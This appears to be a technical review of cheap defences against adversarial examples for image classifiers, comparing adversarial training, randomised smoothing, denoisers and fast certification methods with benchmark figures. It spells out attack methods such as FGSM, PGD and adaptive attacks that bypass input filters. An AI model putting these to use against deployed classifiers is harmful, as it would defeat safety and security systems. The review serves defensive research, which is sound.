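# Low-cost defences against adversarial attacks, and how much less they protect than adversarial training

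## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and what it costs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model err. Most of what researchers know about the problem comes from image classification, but malware detectors and language models are also vulnerable. The best-tested defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs generated against it as it trains. This gives partial protection but makes training take several times as much computation. Organisations with little hardware or few specialists therefore look for less demanding defences: a filter that cleans the input, a vote over the model's outputs on noisy copies of the input, a small model trained to imitate a robust large one, a faster version of adversarial training, or a screening model in front of a chatbot. Judging how much protection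 these give up requires knowing what attacks can do and how well full adversarial training defends against them.

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) laid a half-transparent geometric pattern over a photograph of a red fox, and the classifier no longer recognised the fox. But six volunteers who sorted similarly masked photographs into ten categories averaged more than 93% correct at every strength of the mask.

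That mask is easy to see, but most research deals with changes that a person would hardly notice. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as horse, ship and truck. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. On the public leaderboard RobustBench, an ordinary network called WideResNet-28-10 classifies 94.78% of unaltered test pictures correctly, but 0.0% when an attacker may change each number by at most 8.

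### What the attacker may change and know

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed, as measured by a norm. The ℓ∞ norm measures the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker can spread across many values or concentrate in a few. The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

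Robust accuracy depends heavily on the size of the attacker's budget. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports that one adversarially trained network keeps 89.71% accuracy at 2/255 and 70.69% at 8/255. The choice of norm can matter more. XCiT-S12, a model trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, has 56.14% accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench. In the tests of *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), where the attacker could alter any 20 of the 1,024 pixels by any amount, the strongest attacks reduced the same model's accuracy to below 10%. A robustness figure therefore applies to a real system only as far as the real attacker resembles the assumed one, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign isn't limited to changes of 8/255.

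A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through everything, including the defence. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the architecture and must either query the model or build adversarial examples on a substitute model and hope that they transfer. A grey-box attacker knows the model but not the defence around it, for instance when a company puts a private filter in front of a model that anyone can download. Many low-cost defences look good against a grey-box attacker. They also need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, because filters are often easy to work around once the attacker knows they are there.

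### Two attacks: FGSM and PGD

The loss L(θ; x, y) measures how wrong a model with weights θ is on input x with correct label y. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ; x, y))

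The attack moves every input value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were linear in the input, this would be the strongest possible attack within the ℓ∞ limit, and it would raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. On CIFAR-10 that sum has 3,072 terms, so changes too small to see can together cause a wrong answer.

Real losses bend, so a large step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

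δₜ₊₁ = clip(δₜ + α · sign(∇ L(θ; x + δₜ, y)), −ε, +ε)

Here δ is the accumulated change, which starts at a random point inside the budget, and the clipping (the "projection") brings any value that has moved past ε back to that limit. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. A value that starts unchanged can reach its limit in four steps in one direction, and the remaining steps allow the direction to change as the gradient shifts.

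### Adversarial training and the k+1 rule

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Formally, it looks for the weights that solve

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ; x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the worst change the attacker could make to one picture. The outer minimum asks for the weights that do best on average against those worst cases. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD supplies an approximation: attack each batch of pictures, then update the weights on the attacked versions.

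Adversarial training takes more compute than ordinary training because it runs an attack at each training step. An ordinary training step runs the model forward once to get the loss and backward once to get gradients. Each PGD step needs another forward and backward pass, and the steps must run in sequence because each starts where the previous one ended. With k attack steps and one weight update, the model makes k+1 passes in each direction instead of one, which means 11 for ten-step PGD and two for FGSM.

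The rule overstates the extra compute a little. In ordinary training, the backward run computes gradients for the activations and for the weights, each taking about as much compute as a forward run, but the attack doesn't need the weight gradients. If a forward run is one unit, an ordinary step takes three units and an attack step two, so ten attack steps plus an update take 23 units, or 7.7 times as much as ordinary training. A popular variant called TRADES also trains on the clean picture, to balance accuracy on altered and unaltered inputs, which adds three or four units. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives a factor of 9 for the common ten-step recipe. Training time also depends on the implementation. In *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026), multi-step training took about 3.5 times as long as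 single-step FGSM training.

### Measuring what remains

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when a stated attack alters the inputs within a stated budget. Because any attack may miss some adversarial examples, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbations within that budget, and a better attack can only lower it.

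Researchers used to choose their own attacks, which made it easy to choose a weak one. The standard replacement is now AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the prediction. The fourth, Square, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that raise the loss. It uses no gradients, and is included because some defences stop gradient-based attacks by spoiling the gradients, without making the model any harder to fool. An image counts as a success for the defence only if all four attacks fail on it.

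### How good adversarial training is

The widest comparison is *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed across four tests with undefended models. The 98 models for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points lower than that of undefended models with matched architectures. The undefended models score around 96%, so errors on ordinary images roughly triple. More than half of the matches use a related architecture rather than the same one, but the 41 exact matches show a similar loss of 7.92 points.

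The average robust accuracy makes low-cost defences look slightly better by comparison than they should, because attacks have cut the bottom five entries in the list to 7.4% or less. Without those entries, the mean rises to about 56%. Adversarial training does worse on harder tasks. The 38 models for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, average 32.12% robust accuracy and lose an average of 17.47 points of clean accuracy. For ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs in a thousand classes, the average robust accuracy is 46.69% and the average loss is 8.52 points, at half the perturbation budget.

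As of April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard is a plain adversarially trained network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Bunzel names a different model as the most robust, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. That model uses MeanSparse, an operation added to an already trained network that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The 75.28% is its accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench also records an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which lowers the model's accuracy to 73.10% and puts it below Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

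The leaderboard omits the best result for adversarial training. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025) reports 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% AutoAttack accuracy for a vision transformer, ViT-L/2.

In September 2026, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues reported a higher robust accuracy, 76.63%, in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, for a network of coupled oscillators trained without adversarial examples. If the result held up, it would undercut the case for adversarial training, but it is too early to rely on it. The network starts from a random internal state, so it needs a different version of AutoAttack, and the score is not directly comparable with those from the standard version. Adversarial examples built on an ordinary ResNet-50 also lowered the network's accuracy further, to 70.59%. An attacker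 with full access should do at least as well as one without it, so the main test must have missed some adversarial examples, and Habibi and colleagues themselves expect that stronger attacks could lower the figure further. The effect is also fragile, since raising the dimension of each oscillator from two to four reduces the accuracy to 0.03%.

These numbers should be compared with a limit of about 90% rather than 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to a large set of training runs and predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90% however much compute is used. In a small study with human volunteers, they found about the same limit for people, because roughly one attacked picture in ten no longer looks like its original label. That still leaves a gap of some 15 points, which they estimate would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to close with present methods.

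The rise to 75% has come largely from more data and longer training. All but the first two models in the table were trained partly or wholly on images from generative models. The second column gives the number of images each model processed, including repeats, assuming the usual 50,000 per epoch.

| Model (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255) | Pictures processed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
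| ResNet-18 | 5 million | 82.36% | 50.49% | Pan and Yao |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 10 million | 84.62% | 55.27% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million | 91.12% | 63.35% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 120 million | 92.44% | 67.31% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | Huang and colleagues |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 500 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
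| ViT-L/2 | 500 million | 95.76% | 74.97% | Wu and colleagues |

For a small organisation, the first row is often the fair comparison. If a low-cost defence on a ResNet-18 reaches 45%, it scores about 5 points lower than adversarial training on the same network and data. The last row uses a much larger model and a hundred times the training, so a comparison with it would not isolate the effect of the defence.

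### Three budgets

"Lightweight" can refer to the compute for training, the compute for each prediction, or the compute and skill needed for testing. Few defences reduce all three, and some reduce one by greatly increasing another.

| Defence | Training | Each prediction | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step adversarial training | about 9 to 11 times ordinary training | one forward pass | AutoAttack is a sound start |
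| Faster adversarial training | **saves**: fewer attack steps | one forward pass | the same, plus a watch for sudden collapse in training |
| Distillation into a small model | needs a robust teacher | **saves**: smaller model | AutoAttack is a sound start |
| Input preprocessing | **saves**: model stays as it is | one forward pass plus a filter | needs an attack built for the filter |
| Purification with a generative model | **saves** if a generative model already exists | many passes of the generative model | needs an adaptive attack that allows for randomness |
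| Randomised smoothing | **saves**: noise replaces the attack | many forward passes | a proof replaces the attack |
| Guard model for a language model | **saves**: language model stays as it is | one pass of a small classifier | needs an attack on guard and model together |

A model needs to be trained only once, and at CIFAR-10 scale even the top models are feasible to train. The leading network of Bartoldson and colleagues took over 10²¹ operations. By their conversion rate, a single H100, a data-centre graphics chip, performs 10²¹ operations in about 27 days. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 run works out at about 43 hours on a large group of Google's TPU accelerators. But these figures are for single successful runs on tiny images. A photograph at the usual ImageNet resolution has 49 times as many pixels, and finding good settings takes many runs.

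The computation needed for each prediction recurs for as long as the system operates, and it limits which models can run on a phone or a camera. Adversarial training doesn't directly add to it, since the finished model still answers in one forward pass. It does so indirectly, because larger networks reach higher robust accuracy. Choosing a different architecture can save some of this computation. Wu and colleagues count 38.81 billion operations per picture for WideResNet-70-16 and 21.85 billion for the smaller transformer ViT-B/2, which is slightly more robust after the same number of epochs. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 70% fewer operations per prediction. Defences based on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise step by step) need more computation. Huang and colleagues note that one kind repeats the denoising for every possible class,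 so a thousand-class task takes far more computation than a ten-class one.

People tend to forget that testing also takes compute, and even for a standard model, researchers use reduced tests to save it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the CIFAR test pictures and leaves out FAB, and its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's. Bartoldson and colleagues ran 40-step PGD for most of their experiments, which takes much less compute than AutoAttack and gives scores about one point too high. These errors are tolerable when the defence is adversarial training. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the full AutoAttack suite found nothing on the adversarially trained models that the two APGD attacks had missed.

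Shortcuts become dangerous when a defence uses randomness or hides gradients. An attacker facing a random defence has to average the gradient over many draws. Habibi and colleagues used 20 draws, so each attack step takes about 20 times as much computation. Huang and colleagues say that RobustBench excludes such defences partly because of this extra computation and partly because adaptive attacks often break them.

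Testing a defence well can depend more on skill in designing attacks than on compute. MeanSparse adds almost no computation, and *MeanSparse* (2024) includes an attack designed against the method. Under that attack, a ResNet-18 still improved from 51.56% to between 53.56% and 55.26%, depending on the setting. A later attack recorded on RobustBench instead substituted an approximation for the added operation when computing gradients. Against it, the large CIFAR-10 model scored 0.6 points below the same network without MeanSparse. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, also just below the original network's 42.66%.

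## What randomised smoothing guarantees, and what the guarantee costs

MeanSparse lost its advantage under a better attack, and a better attack could lower any measured robust accuracy. A certificate holds against every attack, because it is a proof that no change to an input within a given radius alters the prediction. Randomised smoothing is the most widely applicable way to get such proofs for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and returns the most common label. Training takes little compute, but a proof can take 100,000 forward passes for a single input. Much recent work tries to reduce that number, but some of the faster methods weaken the guarantee, and one probably loses it.

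### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Let f be any classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when Gaussian noise disturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Work on smoothing usually puts colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 typically moves each value by about a quarter of its full range. Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common label, A, on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if p_A is above one half, g returns A for every input within ℓ2 distance

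R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

of x. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Their full theorem also uses the probability of the runner-up class, but this simpler form is the one that people compute in practice.

The proof works by finding the worst classifier that fits what the defender knows. Suppose there are only two classes, A and B, and the attacker adds a change δ to the input. The cloud of noisy copies then moves by δ and keeps its shape. The defender knows only that f returned A on a share p_A of the original cloud. Among the classifiers that fit this fact, the worst is the one that returns A on the smallest share of the shifted cloud.

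The worst f returns B wherever the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, that ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ and is constant at right angles to it. The boundary of the worst f is therefore a flat plane perpendicular to δ. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the best statistical test for telling two distributions apart.) The problem now has one dimension. The plane lies at distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the original input, and the attack moves the centre of the cloud towards it by ‖δ‖. The share of noisy copies that still get label A is

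Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64. An attacker who moves the input by 0.5 can reduce the share for A from 90% to 61% at worst, and A still wins.

The argument holds for any architecture of f and any method of finding δ. Cohen and colleagues also proved that R is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from the class probabilities alone. For any change longer than R, there is some f with those class probabilities for which the smoothed classifier fails.

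An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 lets an attacker change one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8, on the 0–255 scale. The usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 allows larger changes, since moving all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of 1.74. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes of at most 2.3/255.

### From noisy copies to a radius

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. The standard algorithm first runs the model on about 100 noisy copies to guess the most common label. It then runs the model on n fresh copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many get that label. From the count it calculates a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the smallest value of p_A that would still give a count this high with probability α. If the bound exceeds one half, the algorithm puts it into the formula and returns the label and radius; otherwise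 it abstains. With α = 0.001, the usual setting, there is at most a 0.1% chance that the algorithm returns a radius for which the guarantee doesn't hold.

The number of copies limits the radius even when the model is perfectly stable. If all n copies get the same label, the bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, or α^(1/n). At α = 0.001 this gives:

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound on p_A | Largest radius |
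|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.501 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

With nine copies the bound is below one half, so the algorithm always abstains. Going from 10,000 copies to 100,000 takes ten times the computation and adds only 0.6σ to the largest radius. A single disagreement matters a good deal in a small sample. If one copy out of 100 disagrees, the largest radius falls from 1.5σ to about 1.35σ.

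A defender who wants a larger radius can raise σ instead, but then the model has to classify noisier pictures. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer ResNet. In their results below, certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

| Noise σ | Largest radius with 100,000 copies | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
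|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.46 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 77% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 1.91 | 66% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 3.81 | 47% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit. None of these classifiers certifies more than 14% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, so none could certify more than that at the 1.74 needed to cover the whole ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in the previous section kept 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Certified accuracy is a proven minimum and accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper bound, but the gap is large. Smoothing defends against small ℓ2 changes, and its certificates lose most of their value when converted to another norm.

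Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 picture and 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet photograph on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. Predicting an ImageNet label from 100 noisy copies took only 0.15 seconds. The smoothed classifier labelled 65% of the photographs correctly and abstained on 12%, most of which it would have got wrong anyway.

A small organisation doesn't necessarily have to certify every input it receives, because the theorem holds for the smoothed classifier whether or not anyone computes the radius. It can certify 500 test pictures once, which at these speeds takes about two hours for CIFAR-10 and 15 for ImageNet, to estimate the share of similar pictures on which an attacker with a given perturbation budget can't change the label. After that, it only needs to compute predictions, though it won't know which individual inputs are safe. Cohen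 and colleagues also point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can push the count towards a tie, so that the predictor abstains at a high rate. Causing these abstentions could itself be an attack on a content filter that sends them to a human reviewer.

### Noise training, or a denoiser in its place

The theorem applies to any f, but the radius is only useful if f classifies noisy pictures well. Ordinary networks don't, because ordinary training doesn't include such noise. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 14, nearly thirty times a certified radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on pictures with Gaussian noise of the same σ. This adds almost nothing to the computation of a training step, whereas ten-step PGD multiplies it by more than seven. However, it requires specially training or fine-tuning a model,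 and the resulting model is less accurate on clean pictures.

An organisation that can't retrain its model can put a denoiser in front of it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, which passes each noisy copy through a denoising network before it reaches the classifier. The theorem then applies to the denoiser and classifier together. Input filters that try to remove an attacker's changes have a poor record, but this denoiser has an easier task. It only has to remove Gaussian noise that the defender added, because the theorem already bounds the effect of the attacker's changes.

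Salman and colleagues trained some denoisers to reproduce the clean picture and others to preserve the classifier's label. Preserving the label worked better on CIFAR-10, but training for it requires gradients from the classifier. They couldn't see the weights of commercial image services, so they trained with substitute classifiers and relied on the denoiser to transfer. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-110 had 3% certified accuracy with no denoiser. A denoiser raised this to 41% with access to the classifier's weights and 20% without, compared with 45% for a network trained on noisy images. The corresponding figures on ImageNet were 4%, 33%, 31% and 52%. The method leaves the classifier unchanged, but as *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes, it still requires training a denoiser, and Salman and colleagues needed a separate one for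 each noise level.

Diffusion models removed that step too, because they are already trained to remove Gaussian noise at many levels. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without training either. They found the diffusion step whose noise level matched the smoothing noise, then ran the denoiser once. Running the full multi-step process would have taken hundreds of times as long. It also made the classifier less accurate, probably because each further step adds some noise back and destroys information about the original picture.

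This method certified 71.1% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%. On CIFAR-10 it certified 63.0% at the same radius, or 65.5% with some fine-tuning. Part of the gain probably comes from the classifier, which was trained on extra data that most of the other networks in the comparison didn't have. The advantage disappears at larger radii. At radius 3.0 on ImageNet, the method certified 13.1%, while the best specially trained network certified 23.4%. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still says that smoothing is limited to small attacks and lowers accuracy on legitimate inputs.

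"Free" in the title refers only to training. Certification takes more computation, because every noisy copy has to pass through a diffusion model as well as a large classifier. On an A100, a data-centre graphics chip, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. For ImageNet they used a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million, and report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image. At that rate, the 10,000 copies they used for each certificate would take about four hours. An organisation with no training budget can get strong certificates this way, provided it needs very few.

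### Device timings and smarter sampling

The problem is worse on small devices, which can't process thousands of copies in parallel. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 picture on three kinds of hardware and compared it with their own faster method, the Laplace bridge. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia board for robots and cameras, and the Raspberry Pi 4 is an inexpensive single-board computer that ran the models on its main processor. SqueezeNet and ShuffleNet are compact networks.

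| Hardware | Network | Ordinary smoothing, per picture | Laplace bridge, per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ResNet-110 | 9.8 s | 0.7 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s |

A Raspberry Pi takes more than eleven minutes to certify one tiny image, even with a compact network. Lin and colleagues found that certifying one ImageNet photograph with a vision transformer took 123.5 seconds on an A100 GPU.

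The safest way to save time is to stop sampling once the answer is clear. Many applications only need to know whether the radius exceeds some fixed value, not the largest provable radius. If that value is 1σ, p_A has to exceed 0.84, and 40 copies that all get the same label are enough to show this at α = 0.001, which makes the remaining 99,960 unnecessary. Difficult inputs, where the copies disagree, need more. Early-stopping methods check the count as it grows, using confidence bounds that remain valid under repeated checks, because checking the ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound repeatedly would raise the failure rate above α. Input-specific methods run a small pilot sample and use it to choose how many copies the input needs.

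Both kinds of method still count the model's actual outputs, so they can keep the original guarantee. The savings vary a lot. In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an early-stopping method took 1.2 seconds per picture, compared with 9.8 for the fixed sample, and certified accuracy at 0.5 fell from 41.4% to 40.9%. An input-specific method took 6.6 seconds and certified 39.3%. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) started from a smaller budget of 10,000 copies, where there is less waste to remove, and its versions of the two methods still averaged 7,281 and 5,883 copies per picture. An eightfold saving would cut the Raspberry Pi's time from eleven minutes to about a minute and a half, which is still too slow for a camera.

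### Surrogates and proxy certificates

Larger savings require replacing the sampling. A learned surrogate is a second network that runs once on the clean input and predicts what share of noisy copies would get each label. Its training data comes from doing the slow sampling in advance. Lin and colleagues report that one such method, Accelerated Smoothing, certifies a CIFAR-10 picture in 0.4 seconds, after 180 to 190 hours spent generating training targets. A surrogate's output is only an estimate of p_A, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on its own.

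Park and colleagues correct for their surrogate's overestimates. They run the surrogate, RRISE, on a held-out set of inputs, compare its predictions with real samples, and find an offset large enough to cover the overestimates on most of the set. For each new input, they subtract the offset from the predicted p_A before calculating the radius. RRISE certified 70.26% of CIFAR-10 pictures at some positive radius with a single forward pass per picture, compared with 70.88% for sampling with 10,000 copies. Including preparation, RRISE takes less total computation than fixed sampling after about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, and less than the adaptive methods after about 200,000.

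That near-tie is at a failure level of 25% for both methods, which means the correction may be wrong on one input in four, whereas ordinary certification allows one in a thousand. The correction also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out set. Park and colleagues discuss this as a matter of gradual change in the data, but it seems more serious for a security tool, because an input that an attacker has altered doesn't come from that distribution. The surrogate also supplies the label itself, from a single pass with no noise, and the proof doesn't rule out adversarial examples built against the surrogate.

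Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, handle altered inputs explicitly. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the received input once and approves the prediction if the model's confidence on the noisy copy exceeds a threshold. To set the threshold, they run the full smoothing certificate on each of 200 to 500 unlabelled clean inputs. An input that passes can't be a false approval, since no attack within the radius changes its prediction. They then choose the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves inputs that fail the full certificate.

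The smoothing theorem carries this over to attacked inputs. An attacker who moves an input by r can raise the probability of approval, but only by the amount the Gaussian formula allows. To keep false approvals below 5% under attack, the calibration has to keep them below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ)

on clean inputs. With σ = 0.5 that is 2.7% at r = 0.14, 0.4% at r = 0.5 and 0.08% at r = 0.75. A calibration set of 500 can't establish a rate below about 0.2%, so at 0.75 the proxy has to reject everything.

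The ImageNet results follow this pattern. At r = 0.14, certification takes one pass instead of 1,950, and the proxy approves 56% of inputs, compared with 70% for the full certificate. At r = 0.5, the approval rates are 29% and 55%. Both methods need another 50 passes to find the label, so the total at r = 0.14 falls from 2,000 passes to 51. Zargarbashi and colleagues also tried running the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an input. This raised approvals to 72%, slightly more than the full certificate alone because some approvals are false, but it took 829 passes on average.

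The user gives up the guarantee for each input. The proxy guarantees only that, averaged over future inputs and calibration sets, at most 5% of inputs will have a flipped prediction that the proxy nevertheless approves. The rate for a particular class may be higher, and the proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control which clean inputs arrive. An attacker who can choose which of thousands of pictures to alter can look for one in the unprotected few per cent. The proxy is therefore reasonable for auditing a large dataset or deciding which inputs deserve the full certificate, which are among the uses Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest. It is a poor fit for a login system, where an attacker may need only one success.

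Some networks can also guarantee a radius for every input in one pass, without smoothing. Their structure limits how fast their output can change, so the radius follows directly from the output. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote 41.2% certified accuracy at r = 0.14 on ImageNet for the best of these networks, LipNeXt-2B, compared with 56.1% for full smoothing in their own tests. Such networks need special training, so this approach doesn't help someone with an existing model.

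### The Laplace bridge and its missing guarantee

Among these methods, Lin and colleagues' has the largest speed-up in measured running time, 494 times for SqueezeNet on a Raspberry Pi, although RRISE and the proxy certificate save more forward passes. They present it as preserving the formal guarantee. The method runs the network once on the clean picture, then approximates the network near that picture by a linear function, which turns Gaussian noise on the input into a Gaussian distribution over the output scores. The Laplace bridge formula converts this into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. Drawing 100,000 samples from it takes almost no time. The method counts how often label A has the highest probability in these samples, applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to that count, and uses Cohen and colleagues' formula to calculate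 the radius.

With σ = 0.5 and a ResNet-110 trained without noise, the method reportedly certifies a remarkable 81.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5. A radius of 0.5 at this noise level requires p_A to be at least 0.84, so this result implies that at least 84% of noisy copies of each of those pictures would get the correct label.

Lin and colleagues' own comparison contradicts this. When they ran ordinary smoothing on the same kind of network, again without noise training, it certified 8.4% of pictures at radius zero and 0.8% at radius 0.5. With 100,000 real copies, sampling error is far too small to explain the difference. On the great majority of pictures, the correct label doesn't win most of the noisy copies. Salman and colleagues report a similarly low figure, 3%, for an ordinary ResNet-110. If the certificate is about the smoothed classifier, most of the p_A values used to compute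 it must be wrong.

The result is very unlikely to hold as a certificate for the original network, even though the method takes its label from a single pass on the received picture. Certified accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, because if no change within 0.5 alters a correct prediction, no attack within 0.5 can succeed on it. Carlini and colleagues write that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of 0.5. They mean undefended classifiers in general and didn't test this ResNet-110, but it would have to be an extraordinary exception to reach 81%.

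The error probably arises before the counting starts. The Clopper–Pearson bound covers only the chance variation in drawing from the Dirichlet distribution, not any mismatch between that distribution and the network's behaviour under noise. Lin and colleagues prove a result about the quality of the approximation, but it only compares the Dirichlet distribution with the Gaussian one, after the linear step. It also assumes small variation in the output scores, contains a constant that they don't calculate, and isn't used to calculate the reported radius. The linear step assumes small noise too, but noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

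Training with noise makes the network stable under noise, which raises the certified accuracy of ordinary smoothing at radius 0.5 from 0.8% to 41.4%. But it slightly lowers the Laplace bridge's score, as one would expect if that score mostly reflected the network's confidence on the clean picture.

This objection is inferred from published numbers. Lin and colleagues ran no attack on their method, and there seems to be no published attack by anyone else, or any reply to the objection. A PGD attack on their ResNet-110 within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 would be quick to run and would help considerably to settle the question. Until someone runs one, the 0.7 seconds and the 494-fold speed-up are best treated as timings of a heuristic confidence score. For a small device, early stopping is therefore the fastest option here that still gives a separate guarantee for every input without a specially built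 network.

### Certificates and security

Even a sound certificate may protect less than it appears to. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in their ICML paper *Position* that current certificates may provide more "security theater" than security. Their main point is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, not whether the current label is right, so an adversarial example can have a certificate too. They describe a useless classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 for every possible input, and would certify all of them at a radius of about 0.67σ.

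They also object that a certificate in one norm gives little protection in another, and almost none against rotating or shifting a picture. They add that published radii can help an attacker by showing where searching for adversarial examples is pointless. For that reason, Cullen and colleagues recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

The objection about certified adversarial examples can be answered because distance is symmetric, a point Zargarbashi and colleagues use to set up their own method. If the received input has a certificate of radius r and the attacker moved it by less than r, the clean original lies inside the certified ball, so the prediction must be the same for both. A system that assumes a budget of r, and rejects any input with a smaller certificate, will never accept a prediction that such an attacker has flipped, apart from the 0.1%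 sampling failures. Attackers can make certified adversarial examples, but only by moving the input by at least the certified radius. The model may still be wrong on the original. This defence requires running the full certification on every input received, so a one-off test on 500 pictures isn't enough.

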